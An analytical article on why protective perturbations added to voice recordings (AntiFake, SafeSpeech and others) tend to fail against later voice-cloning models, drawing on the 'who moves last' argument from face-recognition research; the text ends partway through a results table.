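# Why protective perturbations fixed at publication lose to future voice-cloning models

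## How voice cloning works and how a perturbation is meant to stop it

Voice cloning produces synthetic speech in a particular person's voice. Current models need only a few seconds of that person talking to speak any text in something close to their voice. The technique has legitimate uses, such as film dubbing and speaking aids for people with speech impairments, but it is also used for fraud. *AntiFake* (Yu, Zhai and Zhang, 2023) recounts a 2019 case in which a caller imitating the voice of a chief executive's boss obtained $243,000. *De-AntiFake* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) cites a later case in which scammers posing as a chief financial officer got an employee to transfer $25 million.

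Anyone who publishes recordings of their voice gives others the material to clone it. One proposed defence is a protective perturbation, a small, computed change to a recording that listeners barely notice but that is meant to make cloning from it fail. The protector adds the perturbation before publishing the recording and cannot revise it afterwards. The cloner, who wants to imitate the voice without consent, chooses a cloning model later. How well the defence works depends first on how these models extract a voice from a recording.

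### From a reference recording to a waveform

Voice-cloning models either speak written text in the target voice (text-to-speech) or replace the voice in someone else's speech while keeping the words (voice conversion). Both types take the target voice from a reference recording, a clip of the person to be imitated. This clip is the only input the protector has any control over.

*Confucius4-TTS* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent text-to-speech model in which a pretrained speech network first turns a speech clip into a long series of feature vectors. A speaker encoder then condenses the series into one fixed-length vector, the speaker embedding, which represents the speaker's voice. During training, the developers give the model one recording of a speaker as the reference and a different recording of the same speaker as the target output. This pushes the encoder towards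 capturing the voice, which the two recordings share, and away from capturing the words.

Next, a language model takes the embedding and the text and produces a sequence of speech tokens, which are discrete codes for short stretches of speech. A second network turns the tokens into a mel-spectrogram, a chart of the sound's energy in each frequency band at each moment, with the bands spaced roughly to match human hearing. This network starts from random noise and refines it into the spectrogram in 25 steps. Finally, a vocoder converts the spectrogram into an audio waveform.

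This model uses the reference recording in more than one place. The second network receives another embedding of the recording, from a separate speaker-verification model, and the recording's mel-spectrogram as a sample of the sound to match. A perturbation that corrupts one of these inputs may leave the others usable.

Other models take in the reference clip as a string of audio tokens, with or without its transcript. Those that use the transcript continue the string with new words, a method that Wang and colleagues trace to VALL-E. Models often combine approaches. *Optimality of FSQ Tokens for Continuous Diffusion for Categorical Data* (2026) describes one that does, CosyVoice 2, whose tokens come from a speech-recognition network and so carry the words well but not necessarily the timbre. The reference tokens therefore set the speaking style, and a speaker embedding supplies the timbre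 at the next stage.

All of this is zero-shot cloning, in which the model imitates a speaker from one short clip without further training. It needs little audio and can run on ordinary hardware. *RVCBench* (Jin, Liao and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 open models and found that clones improve steeply as the clip grows to about 8 to 12 seconds, and only slowly after that. *ZONOS3-Mini Technical Report* (Clark, Mejjoute and colleagues, 2026) presents a zero-shot model that runs in real time on a laptop or smartphone.

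The alternative is fine-tuning, where the cloner continues a model's training on recordings of the target speaker. This takes more audio and some computing, and usually gives a closer likeness. It has also become quick. *Alania-2* (Saygili, Kaplaner and colleagues, 2026) describes a Turkish system that offers both kinds of cloning. It reports that a small set of added weights, trained in about two minutes, raised speaker similarity well above that of the system's zero-shot mode. If a perturbation works only against zero-shot cloning, a cloner can therefore get around it fairly easily by fine-tuning.

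### What the protector computes

A digital recording is a list of numbers, x, with 16,000 or more for each second of sound. The protector looks for a second list of the same length, δ, and publishes x + δ. Fan and colleagues require that x + δ sound to human listeners like the same speaker as x. They also require that the clone a model M makes from it, M(x + δ), not sound like that speaker to people or pass as that speaker with verification software. The size of δ must stay within a set limit, ε.

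A common cap is ε = 8/255, or about 0.031, on a waveform scaled from −1 to 1, so no number in the waveform may change by more than about 3% of the largest possible amplitude. *SafeSpeech* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses this value, which is familiar from research on images, where brightness runs from 0 to 255 and the cap allows a change of eight levels. In audio, a change that is inaudible under a loud vowel can be heard as a hiss in a pause, and perturbations of this size are often audible. When Zhang and colleagues played protected clips to 80 people, 98% recognised the same speaker, but the group rated the clips' naturalness at only 3.19 on a scale from 0 to 5.

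Some designs therefore replace the single cap with a model of hearing. Yu and colleagues penalise changes according to how sensitive the ear is to each frequency. *Silence-the-Mimic* (Xu, 2026) estimates how much added sound the speech would mask in each frequency band at each moment. After each round of computation, it cuts the perturbation back to that limit plus a chosen tolerance.

The protector normally doesn't know the cloner's model, so they compute δ using a surrogate, which is a known cloning model or just its speaker encoder. They pass the recording through the surrogate's encoder to get an embedding, then work out whether slightly increasing or decreasing each number in the recording would move the embedding in the desired direction. They change all the numbers a little accordingly, trim any change that exceeds the limit, and repeat the process, typically hundreds or thousands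 of times. Each change is tiny, but neural networks can respond strongly to many small changes that all move the embedding in the same direction.

Random noise reduces the similarity between clone and speaker much less than a protective perturbation does. When Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a model on clean recordings, the similarity was 0.604. It fell to 0.472 when the recordings contained random noise and to 0.204 when they contained the researchers' own perturbation.

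The desired direction can be of two sorts. An untargeted perturbation only drives the embedding away from the real speaker, wherever it may land. A targeted one steers it towards some other person. Huang, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Defending Your Voice*, combine the two. With E for the speaker encoder and y for a recording of another speaker, they look for the δ that minimises

‖E(x + δ) − E(y)‖ − λ‖E(x + δ) − E(x)‖

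while keeping δ within the limit ε. The first term shrinks as the embedding approaches the other speaker, the second rewards distance from the real one, and λ, which they set to 0.1, weighs the second against the first.

One practical reason to steer the embedding toward a target is that pushing it too far can make synthesis collapse into silence or whistling, as Yu and colleagues observe, and the cloner can then tell that something is wrong with the recording. Xu finds that aiming at a real speaker's embedding makes the protected recording sound better, whereas Yu and colleagues got slightly better quality without a target (3.44 against 3.32 out of 5) and about equal protection either way.

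Tests of a perturbation differ in how much the protector knows about the cloning model. In a white-box test, the surrogate is the cloning model itself, so the perturbation fits it exactly. In a black-box test, the protector has not used the cloning model's internals, and the perturbation works only if its effect carries over from the surrogate, which researchers call transfer. The two models can still be very similar. For one of their black-box tests, Huang and colleagues trained a surrogate that had the same architecture as the cloning model and differed only in its starting weights. A protector who posts a recording online does not even know which family of models the cloner will use, so white-box results are best read as an upper bound on the protection they can expect.

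### How researchers score a clone

Most studies judge clones with a speaker-verification system, the kind of software a bank might use to check a caller's identity. It turns two recordings into embeddings, compares them, and accepts them as one speaker if their similarity exceeds a threshold. The acceptance rate is the share of cloned clips that the system accepts as the real speaker, and the protector wants it low. Researchers usually set the threshold where the system rejects genuine speakers as often as it accepts impostors. Huang and colleagues set theirs at 0.683, where both error rates were 5.6%.

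The reported rates describe how protection affects clones that would otherwise have worked. Huang and colleagues kept only conversions that verification had accepted before protection, and Fan and colleagues kept only the 739 of 750 clones that had fooled at least one system. Yu and colleagues report the complement, the share of previously successful clones that the system now rejects.

That yes-or-no decision is based on speaker similarity, the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings. The score is 1 when the embeddings point in the same direction and near 0 for unrelated voices. Zhang and colleagues count a voice as cloned when the score is above 0.25. This threshold is not necessarily laxer than 0.683, because the two belong to different speaker encoders, each with its own scale.

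Naturalness was first measured with listening tests, in which people rate clips, usually from 1 to 5, and researchers average the ratings into a mean opinion score. Many papers now use a neural network such as NISQA to predict the score. Researchers can score the protected recording or the clone. The protector always wants the recording to score high, but designs differ on the clone. Yu and colleagues want the cloner to get a natural-sounding voice that belongs to nobody in particular. Zhang and colleagues want the clone to sound bad because, they argue, a fraudster can use a good synthetic voice even if it resembles the wrong person.

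Word error rate measures how intelligible the clone is. A speech recogniser transcribes it, and the researcher divides the number of wrong, missing and extra words by the number of words in the intended text. Because extra words count, the rate can exceed 100%.

### AttackVC, AntiFake and SafeSpeech

Huang and colleagues presented their 2020 method, which later papers call AttackVC, as the first known attempt to disturb voice conversion in this way. It addressed models with a content encoder for the words, a speaker encoder for the voice, and a decoder that combines the two. The researchers tried using the perturbation to push three different things away from the speaker: the decoder's output, the speaker embedding, and the embedding produced by feeding the output back into the speaker encoder. Only pushing the speaker embedding directly worked well on both of their models, and it saved time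 because it skipped the decoder. They applied the perturbation to spectrograms, so their limits of 0.05 and 0.075 are not on the same scale as the limit of 0.031 for waveforms.

Their listening tests also suggest how well cloning worked in 2020. For one model, AUTOVC, listeners judged the unprotected clones to be the same speaker in only about 27% of votes, so by ear there was not much to protect against. When the speech was protected, they judged the clones to be definitely a different speaker in 54% to 68% of votes. The other model cloned better, with at least 82% of votes for the same speaker without protection and 41% to 58% for definitely a different speaker with it.

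AttackVC computes its perturbation for one model at a time. Yu and colleagues designed AntiFake for a protector who does not know which model to expect. Its main idea is to use several surrogates at once, because one encoder alone had not been enough against synthesizers built on others. AntiFake adds up the errors of four speaker encoders that differ in architecture, training data and embedding length (128 to 1,024 numbers), and searches for a perturbation that misleads all of them. Many synthesizers average the embeddings of short segments, and optimising only that average can stall while a few segments still identify the speaker. AntiFake therefore also processes the recording in segments and puts more weight on those whose embeddings have moved least.

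The person protecting a recording also listens to five candidate voices and rates how different each sounds from their own. AntiFake combines these ratings with the distances between embeddings to choose a target. The computation took a little over three minutes per sample on a single graphics card. To test AntiFake, the team generated 60,000 clones of 100 speakers, picked 600 that fooled both a verification system and human listeners, and repeated the cloning from protected recordings. The three verification systems rejected between 98.5% and 100% of the new clones.

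AttackVC and AntiFake both address zero-shot cloning. SafeSpeech, by Zhang and colleagues, is for recordings that a cloner might also use for fine-tuning. Training improves a model by reducing its error on the recordings it receives. Unlike the other two methods, SafeSpeech computes a perturbation that makes this error small beforehand, so training has almost nothing left to correct and the model learns little about the voice. It uses the text-to-speech model BERT-VITS2 as a surrogate, and a second term in the computation pulls the surrogate's output towards random noise. BERT-VITS2 has eight training objectives. SafeSpeech uses only the one that compares mel-spectrograms, because nearly every speech generator produces something that can be compared this way, which makes the perturbation less dependent on the surrogate.

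After fine-tuning on clean recordings, BERT-VITS2 produced clones with a similarity of 0.604 and a word error rate of 24%. When the recordings were protected with SafeSpeech, the figures were 0.204 and 99.6%, so the cloned speech was unintelligible. With AntiFake they were 0.254 and 49%, a better result than its zero-shot design would suggest. The comparison somewhat favors SafeSpeech, because its perturbations were computed on BERT-VITS2 itself, while AntiFake's were computed on other encoders. The two methods differ mostly in their effect on intelligibility, which AntiFake was not designed to reduce.

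Of the three, AntiFake makes the strongest claim about models its designers had not seen, a protection rate above 95% "even to unknown black-box models". Yu and colleagues reason that every good speaker encoder must place recordings of one person close together and those of different people far apart, so a change in the sound that misleads four dissimilar encoders should also mislead a fifth. Their evidence on unknown models is weaker than the percentage suggests, because only the commercial service ElevenLabs was truly unknown. They acknowledge that the encoders of the four open-source synthesizers in their tests overlapped with the ones AntiFake computes against.

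The AntiFake paper concedes in its discussion section that the tool may not be "future-proof", because new synthesizers might do without speaker embeddings or better purification (processing that removes the perturbation before cloning) might appear. The first possibility was already more than speculation, given models like VALL-E, which generate speech by continuing a string of audio tokens. In *Challenges in Protection against Deepfakes in Speech*, Pal, Juvela and colleagues note that in models based on audio tokens or diffusion (generation that starts from noise), the speaker's identity is often part of the generation process itself, so a perturbation has no fixed vector to disturb.

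Ning Zhang, one of AntiFake's designers, was more optimistic in *Defending your voice against deepfakes*, a news item from Washington University in St. Louis, where the team worked. Zhang did not claim to know what would come next in voice technology, but expected the general strategy to keep working, "even if the engineering specifics may need to shift". New engineering can protect recordings published after it arrives, but not the ones that cloners have already saved.

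## The argument from who moves last

Research on photographs produced a formal argument about the disadvantage of acting first. In 2020, researchers at the University of Chicago released Fawkes, a tool that perturbs people's photos before they post them. It is meant to make face-recognition systems built from those photos fail to recognise the person later. Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues argued in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (2021) that no tool of this kind can protect people for long, however clever its perturbations are.

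In their setting, a user posts perturbed photos, and a company continually collects labelled photos from the web to train a recognition model. They follow the convention in research on data poisoning (corrupting a model's training data) and call the user the "attacker" and the company the "defender", even though the company invades the user's privacy. The user corresponds to the protector in voice cloning, and the company to the cloner.

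### One round and many rounds

The standard test of such a tool amounts to a one-round game. The protector takes a set of photos X with identity labels Y, computes perturbed versions X_adv, and gives X_adv and Y to the company, which trains a model f on them. Then f classifies a new, unperturbed photo of the same person. The protector wins if f misidentifies the person and the perturbed photos still look close enough to the originals. The company gets only one model and one attempt, so a win shows only that the perturbation works against that model.

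Radiya-Dixit and colleagues replace this with a game played in rounds. In each round, the protector perturbs and posts some new photos, and the company adds them to its collection. Both sides may change their methods between rounds, but photos already posted stay as they were. Old photos also stay useful to the company because faces change slowly, so a model trained on photos of someone at 20 can reliably recognise them at 30.

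This gives the company a retroactive strategy. If in round i it finds a training method that withstands the perturbations used up to some earlier round j, it can train only on photos collected up to round j. The resulting model recognises the person in new pictures, whatever tool that person now uses, so the company doesn't have to defeat the latest perturbation.

The company can find such a method in two ways. An "oblivious" company knows nothing about the perturbations and waits for better recognition models, as a waiting cloner would. An adaptive one runs the protection tool on its own photos and trains a model to give the original and perturbed versions similar embeddings. Making a model robust to perturbations is usually hard because an opponent can compute new ones against the improved model, but here the perturbation is already fixed, so the task is much easier. The protector can't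 adapt in the same way, since the company's model is usually secret and the protector never learns whether the perturbation worked.

### Why they deny that there is an arms race

People who build protection tools often call the contest an arms race. A UChicago news item describes a "cat-and-mouse arms race" between the Fawkes developers and Microsoft's Azure face-recognition system. In Communications of the ACM, a developer of another photo tool warns that its perturbations may not fool the next generation of algorithms, and calls this "something of an arms race". WashU reports a similar view from Ning Zhang, who hopes AntiFake's strategy will outlast its current engineering.

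Radiya-Dixit and colleagues argue that a protector who falls behind cannot catch up the way a side in an arms race can, because a better perturbation can only go on photos that nobody has collected yet. *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (Hönig, Rando and colleagues, 2024), which shares two authors with the earlier paper, describes an example. After Hönig, Rando and colleagues broke Glaze, a tool meant to stop image models from copying an artist's style, its developers released a version aimed at the methods used in the attack. Art published with the older versions remained as exposed as before. The paper extends the point to similar protections for video and audio.

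According to *Data Poisoning is Hitting a Wall*, an ICLR Blogposts commentary on the 2021 paper, the paper's reviewers were reluctant to accept how final its conclusion was. The commentators accept the argument but would still like a technical stopgap while legislation catches up.

The retroactive strategy carries over easily to voice. A cloner saves a recording, waits for a model that withstands the recording's perturbation, and ignores the speaker's later, better-protected recordings. One short clip may be enough. Xu reports computing perturbations up to 45 times faster than earlier methods, which makes new recordings easier to protect but doesn't help those already published.

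### The growing set of models

For voice, the argument can take the form of a single condition. With x for the original recording and δ for the perturbation, as before, let m(x + δ) be the clone that method m produces. S is its similarity to the speaker's voice, and τ is the threshold at which it passes as the speaker. M_t is the set of all cloning methods available at time t, including any cleaning of the recording beforehand. Protection holds at time t only if

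max over m in M_t of S(m(x + δ), x) < τ.

The condition uses the maximum because a cloner can try many methods and keep the best result. Research on voice anonymisation, which disguises a speaker's identity but keeps the words, already measures privacy this way. *The First VoicePrivacy Attacker Challenge* (Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues, 2025) defines a system's privacy as the lowest error rate that any attacker achieves against it. Hönig and colleagues let an art forger choose the best of four methods for each image, and the results were at least as good as those from a single attempt on unprotected art.

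The set of available cloning methods, M_t, never shrinks, because nobody can take back an open model once people have downloaded it. Adding methods to the set can't lower its maximum, so the best clone of a given recording can never get worse over time. Once that clone reaches τ, the recording permanently loses its protection.

This argument simplifies in two ways. It assumes that cloning methods stay available, but a company can withdraw or alter a cloning service it hosts, so a few methods do disappear. It also assumes that whoever or whatever judges the clone stays the same, but a bank could install better verification software and start rejecting clones that used to pass. Neither exception helps much against open models used to fool human listeners, whose hearing does not improve the way software does.

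In the talk *A collection of things you can (and can not do)*, Carlini (2022), who co-wrote the face paper, reduced the difficulty to the order of two logical quantifiers. The protector needs a single perturbation that works for all models. Research on adversarial examples mostly shows something weaker, that for each model there exists a perturbation that fools it. A protector who could choose δ again for every new model would need only the weaker claim.

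None of this proves that protection will fail, because similarity can keep rising without ever reaching the threshold. If the best similarity went from 0.10 to 0.15 to 0.175, approaching 0.20, and the threshold were 0.25, clones would improve every year but none would reach it. The argument must also assume that a model able to withstand this particular perturbation will at some point appear. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues include the same condition in their retroactive strategy, which begins once the company has found a resistant training method.

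### Will a resistant model appear?

The protector's own requirements give one reason to expect such a model. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues assume that people can still identify the user in the perturbed photos, and Fan and colleagues require the same of protected speech. If listeners recognise the speaker in x + δ, the recording still contains the information that identifies the voice. Human hearing can extract that information despite the perturbation, so a machine could in principle do so too.

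But recognising a voice is easier than imitating it. Someone who recognises a friend on a bad phone line compares a few cues with a memory built up over years. A cloning model has only the clip and must produce new speech, including sounds the clip may not contain.

This objection weakens the premise but doesn't refute it. Listeners should accept a clone that reproduces only the cues by which they recognise the speaker in the protected clip. With a long enough recording, a cloner could even splice short fragments of it into new sentences, which would sound like the speaker because the fragments do. The argument is weaker for clones meant to fool verification software, which may depend on features that people don't notice and that the perturbation has damaged.

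A resistant model is therefore possible, but somebody still has to build it. *Make Identity Unextractable yet Perceptible* (2025), a paper on protecting photos, treats such models as close to inevitable. It describes perturbations as exploiting weaknesses in neural networks that developers keep finding and fixing, so old perturbations gradually stop working.

Cloning models are getting better at handling poor recordings. *Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS* (2026) presents a model designed to work from noisy, echoing or unclear reference clips without a separate denoising step. Its clones reached a speaker similarity of 76% with noisy clips and 74% with echoing ones, much higher than ElevenLabs v3 with denoising switched on. But a protective perturbation, unlike ordinary noise, pushes a speaker encoder in a particular direction, so a model that handles ordinary noise can still fail on it.

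In the benchmark by Jin and colleagues, about half of the 18 models produced nearly as intelligible speech from noisy clips as from clean ones. Yet perturbations from SafeSpeech and a variant of it impaired most of the 18. Jin and colleagues conclude that better cloning does not automatically bring robustness. Their results count against assuming that a resistant model must already exist or that one will emerge automatically as the technology improves.

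They also urge developers to make robustness a goal of its own and to train models with perturbed references in mind. Developers already have a commercial reason to make models more robust, because ordinary customers upload bad recordings. The bar for a resistant model is also fairly low. As Radiya-Dixit and colleagues point out about faces, a new model only has to withstand the perturbations already on old pictures, and can remain vulnerable to new ones computed against it.

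The makers of Fawkes concede much of this in *SoK*, a survey of tools against face recognition (Wenger, Shan and colleagues, 2021). They write that no existing tool gives strong protection as recognition systems evolve. Someone who has a protected photo can keep trying to break the protection and needs to succeed only once, even if that takes a month or a year. Wenger and colleagues suggest that developers look for provable guarantees.

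*Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations* (2026) describes earlier work on image classifiers that derives a certified upper limit on how accurate a model trained on perturbed images can become. To guarantee protection, a voice protector would need a similar limit on how well any future model can clone. The limit could not cover every way of extracting the voice, because human listeners can still hear it in the protected recording. It would have to cover a restricted class of models, and a future model might fall outside that class.

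### If the perturbation is audible

The human-listener premise can fail if the perturbation changes the voice enough. In *RoVo* (2025), which perturbs speech at the embedding level, only about half of the participants rated protected speech as very or somewhat similar to the original speaker, whereas nearly all listeners in SafeSpeech recognised the speaker.

People are not very good at matching voices even without perturbation, though. In a listening test in *Who is Real Bob?* (2019), a study of attacks on speaker recognition, 42.2% of participants judged two unperturbed clips of one person to come from different speakers. When one clip was perturbed, the figure rose only to 54.0%. A low rate of recognition may therefore be due as much to the listeners as to the perturbation.

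If a perturbation destroys information about the voice, the protection could last. Under the data-processing inequality, a basic result in information theory, processing a file cannot add information about the voice it came from. A future model could fill the gap with a plausible voice, but the cloner could not tell whether it was the right one without other recordings. However, destroying this information can also make the speaker harder to recognise, and a podcast host or an actor usually wants to be recognised. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues' argument explicitly excludes tools that hide or replace a face, because people can no longer recognise the user.

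An audible change to a recording does not necessarily remove much information about the speaker's voice. *SceneGuard* (2025) describes a protection that adds audible background noise suited to the scene, mainly to disrupt training on someone's recordings. In zero-shot cloning, it lowered average speaker similarity only from 0.618 to 0.588, and the share of clones with similarity above 0.7 from 20.0% to 13.3%.

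A machine may recognise a speaker even when people no longer can. The VoicePrivacy challenges test anonymisation systems whose output sounds like someone else. They measure the attacker's error rate at the threshold where false matches and missed matches are equally common, so 50% means that the attacker is guessing. Tomashenko and colleagues report that when organisers invited teams to attack seven such systems, the best attackers cut the error rates by 7 to 18 percentage points. *The Third VoicePrivacy Challenge* (2026) adds that the ranking of the systems changed under stronger attacks, and that cues other than timbre, including the timing of speech, can identify a speaker.

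Still, the best anonymisation systems kept the error rate above 25% against these attackers. Removing information seems to provide some protection that better models do not quickly undo, but it also removes the recognisable voice that protective perturbations are meant to preserve.

### Eighteen chances

Even if each model has only a small chance of resisting a perturbation, a cloner who can try many models can have a large chance of finding one that does. Suppose that each of the 18 models in the benchmark by Jin and colleagues had a 5% chance of resisting a given perturbation, and that these chances were independent. The probability that all 18 fail would be 0.95^18, or about 40%, which leaves a 60% chance that at least one resists. With 45 models, that chance would be 90%. The 5% figure and the independence are assumptions made for illustration.

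Independence is unrealistic, because developers reuse each other's encoders, training data and designs. Jin and colleagues sort their 18 models into three broad families. If either all or none of the models in each family resisted, there would be only three independent chances of resistance, and the probability that at least one model resists would drop to about 14%.

*What Makes a Good Audio Prompt for Zero-Shot TTS?* (Turetzky and Adi, 2026) provides indirect evidence that models behave alike. The study analysed hundreds of thousands of outputs from four models and found that largely the same clips of a speaker gave the closest likeness in each model. The clips that gave intelligible speech varied much more between models. The clips were not protected, but the result suggests that different models rely on similar features of a voice, which one perturbation could disturb in all of them.

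A more cautious calculation allows for this. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the perturbation exploits a weakness all cloning models will always share, in which case none will ever resist it. Otherwise, each model independently has a 10% chance of resisting. Any single model still has a 5% chance of resisting, but the chance that at least one of 18 does is now about 42%, and it cannot exceed 50% no matter how many models appear. If all 18 failed to resist, the probability that the weakness is shared would rise from 50% to about 87%.

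If many models fail to clone a protected voice, that is evidence that the protection may last. The strength of the evidence depends on how different the models are. Results from eighteen models built on similar encoders are weak evidence about a nineteenth that processes speech differently. Similarity between models can also help the cloner, because once one developer finds an encoder that withstands the perturbation, others can adopt it.

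### Do faces and voices present the same problem?

Face-protection tools such as Fawkes corrupt the data that someone will use to train a recognition system. In zero-shot cloning, the cloner instead feeds the protected recording into a model that is already trained. This looks more like evasion, where someone fools a working system, for example by wearing patterned glasses in front of a security camera. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues say that evasion favours the person being watched, which might suggest that people protecting their voices are in a better position than Fawkes users.

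A person evading a camera's recognition system has an advantage because they move last. The operator has to install the system first, and the person walking past can then choose a disguise that defeats it. If the disguise stops working, they can choose another one the next day. A published voice recording with a protective perturbation is also an input to a model, but it is fixed before the cloner picks the model. The evader would face the same problem if the operator kept the footage and searched it again with next year's software.

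| Situation | Fixed first | Chosen afterwards | Moves last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbed photos posted online | the photos | the recognition model | the company |
| Disguise worn in front of a live camera | the recognition model | the disguise | the person in disguise |
| Zero-shot cloning from a published clip | the clip | the cloning model | the cloner |
| Fine-tuning on published clips | the clips | the base model and training procedure | the cloner |

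The same kind of perturbation can work well for someone who moves last. *TTS-Guard* (2026) presents a way for the owner of a speech model to check whether a rival service is running a stolen copy. The owner sends perturbed clips to the service, whose model is already deployed, and checks how it responds. This worked 96.4% of the time on average across five systems, and it remained effective after common audio processing, changes to the model and purification. The owner also has an advantage besides moving last, because a stolen copy resembles a model the owner knows, while a voice protector has to anticipate models that nobody has built yet.

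Moving first is also less of a problem when the attacker has few options. *Preemptive defense against re-identification attacks on voice anonymization via adversarial perturbation* (2026) describes such a case. To unmask an anonymised speaker, an attacker runs known recordings of that person through the same anonymiser and compares the output with the anonymised speech. The defender cannot know which verification system the attacker will use, so the perturbation targets the anonymiser, which this attack has to use. Voice cloning has no comparable step that every cloner must use.

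Fine-tuning is the closer formal parallel to the face tools, since the cloner trains a model on the protected recordings. It also gives the cloner more choices after publication. Hönig and colleagues found that switching from the Glaze developers' training script to a standard public one weakened Glaze considerably, even before they tried to get around it. SafeSpeech likewise has to work for whatever base model and training settings a cloner chooses.

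But zero-shot cloning is closer to face recognition than the label "data poisoning" suggests. In the main experiments by Radiya-Dixit and colleagues, the company doesn't train on the user's photos, just as a zero-shot cloner doesn't train on the speaker's recordings. It runs the photos through an already trained encoder, stores the embeddings, and matches new pictures to the nearest one. A successful perturbation misplaces the stored embedding, much as AntiFake does with a speaker embedding.

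#### Feedback and targets

A cloner can listen to the clone, compare it with the recording, and try another model if the clone sounds wrong. A face-recognition company with millions of photos lacks this advantage and may not notice that its model has learned the wrong face for some of them. Fan and colleagues mention poor first results as one sign by which a cloner would know that a recording is protected.

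Radiya-Dixit and colleagues get similar feedback by having the face system check its own confidence. It runs its most accurate model first and switches to a more robust one if no stored face is a close match. Users could respond by working together to perturb one person's photos to match another's face, so that the system finds a close but false match. The company could then add a detector for perturbed photos. Users lose here too, because they have to choose their perturbations before the company chooses its checks.

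The equivalent for voice is a targeted perturbation, which produces clones that sound natural but like the wrong person, so they are less likely to make a cloner suspicious. But a cloner who listens to both the clone and the protected recording will hear two different people, because the recording still sounds like the original speaker. Software that compares the two might miss the difference, because the perturbation can also shift the recording's embedding towards the wrong person. A fraudster who clones thousands of voices automatically might therefore miss failures that someone interested in one victim would notice.

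The number of targets also affects how hard the attack is. A face-recognition company needs a model that is accurate for everybody, so it may not want to sacrifice accuracy to identify the few people who use Fawkes. Someone cloning one voice can use a model that is worse in general but works on that clip. The task is even easier for someone who doesn't mind which voice they clone. Hönig and colleagues note that protection has to hold for every artist, while a forger may need to succeed with only some.

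A voice-cloning model needs more information than a face-recognition system, because it has to generate speech in the right voice rather than just pick the right name. So evidence that newer face models withstand old perturbations would suggest, but not prove, that newer cloning models will too.

### Could secret randomness help?

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues mention in a footnote one way that protection might withstand adaptive training. A company can train against a protection tool because the tool treats everyone's photos in a similar way. If each user's perturbations depended on a secret random number, a model trained to withstand one user's perturbations might still fail on another's. They say that no existing tool achieves this and that designing one is an open problem.

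*Enkidu* (2025) takes a step in this direction for voice protection, though for other reasons. It describes a tool that computes a perturbation pattern for each user from a few clean recordings, then repeats it across everything that user publishes. This is fast enough for real-time use. The pattern is personal, but it is not designed as a secret key, and repetition gives a cloner many samples of it to study. Each user's pattern also has to disrupt the same kinds of speaker encoder, so a model trained on patterns from many users might learn to ignore all patterns of this kind.

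The closest test of secret randomness in speech comes from voice anonymisation. *The First VoicePrivacy Attacker Challenge Evaluation Plan* (2024) assumes attackers who have the anonymisation system but not the random numbers it draws for each recording. They can run the system themselves with their own random numbers and train on the output. Tomashenko and colleagues found that the best attackers cut error rates by 25% to 44% relative to the baseline attack. One of the seven systems chose at random between two different methods for each recording, and the best team against it used an encoder trained on a mixture of datasets. Secret random numbers did not stop attackers from learning what the outputs had in common. These systems were not designed to prevent robustness to one user's recordings from carrying over to another's, so a scheme built for that purpose might do better.

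Such a scheme is hard to design because a protected recording, unlike an encrypted message, has to remain recognisable to listeners who have no key. A model that processes sound as they do would not need a key either. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues also point out that randomness would not stop a company that waits. The secret number determines which perturbation a recording receives, but that perturbation is fixed once the recording is published.

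## What the face-recognition experiments found

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues tested their argument on Fawkes and on LowKey, a similar tool released as a web application in January 2021. Like the voice tools, both compute perturbations against known surrogate models, and they protect against other models only if the perturbations transfer. The team tested two versions of Fawkes: the original release, 0.3, from July 2020, and a major update, 1.0, from April 2021.

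Fawkes worked well at first. Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2020) proposed it as a defence against companies such as Clearview.ai, which build recognition models from photos on the web. They trained commercial services from Microsoft, Amazon and Face++ on their own perturbed photos, then submitted ordinary photos of the same people. *Fawkes* reports that the protection was 100% successful against all three services.

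### How the test worked

The 2021 experiments used FaceScrub, a collection of over 50,000 pictures of 530 celebrities. In each run, one celebrity played the user. The researchers treated 70% of that person's pictures as posted online and perturbed these with the tool's strongest setting. They left the other 30% unperturbed to represent new photos that a stalker or a security camera might take.

The company in the experiment used a feature extractor, the face equivalent of a speaker encoder, to compute and store embeddings of everyone's posted pictures. It then gave each new picture the name attached to the closest stored embedding (nearest-neighbour matching). The error rate is the share of the user's new pictures that got the wrong name, so a high rate means good protection. Each reported rate is an average over 20 runs with different users.

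### Waiting for a better model

To imitate a company that simply waits, the researchers tested seven extractors trained without the tools in mind. Fawkes 0.3 raised the error rate substantially only on WebFace, the surrogate it had computed its perturbations against. Version 1.0 used a newer surrogate, Celeb1M, and caused 100% error on it. Its perturbations also worked on three older extractors, but they failed on MagFace, a face-recognition method from March 2021, and on CLIP, OpenAI's general model for matching images with text, which the researchers had fine-tuned on faces.

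LowKey did better than Fawkes. It worked on all the conventional face models, including MagFace, and failed only on the fine-tuned CLIP. The team's code page, *Oblivious and adaptive "defenses" against poisoning attacks on facial recognition systems*, uses the actor Adam Sandler as its example. MagFace recognised every new picture of him when he used Fawkes, but none when he used LowKey. CLIP's error rate with LowKey was 24%.

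These results are weaker evidence than they first appear that waiting for newer models defeats a perturbation. Fawkes 0.3 failed on extractors older than itself, so its failure on MagFace has little to do with time. MagFace came out a month before Fawkes 1.0, and CLIP came out in the same month as LowKey. The tests mostly show that perturbations fail on models unlike the surrogate. A future model may well be unlike the surrogate too, but no tool in these tests worked against every model of its day and then failed against a later one.

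CLIP also needed adjustment to be both accurate and resistant to LowKey. Without fine-tuning, it named 83% of ordinary pictures correctly and had an error rate of 29% under LowKey. Fine-tuning on faces raised its accuracy above 95% but removed most of its resistance. The researchers then averaged the weights of the two versions, giving the fine-tuned one a weight of 0.6, and got 92% accuracy on ordinary pictures and 16% error under LowKey. They single out 0.6 as a value that gave both accuracy and robustness, which suggests that they used the LowKey results to choose it. A company that didn't know about LowKey might have kept the fine-tuned version, which was more accurate but more vulnerable.

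A separate experiment with ImageNet, a standard test in which models label everyday photos, gives a better view of change over time. The researchers took four models that were available in 2015 and computed perturbations against all of them together, with a limit of 16/255, twice the cap that SafeSpeech uses for voice. The share of pictures for which the right label was among the four models' five best guesses fell from 93% to 0%. They then gave the same pictures to later models. A selection of the results, counting only each model's first guess, looks like this:

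| Model | Date | Accuracy on clean pictures | Accuracy on perturbed pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | December 2015 | 76% | 8% |
| ResNeXt-101 | November 2016 | 79% | 15% |
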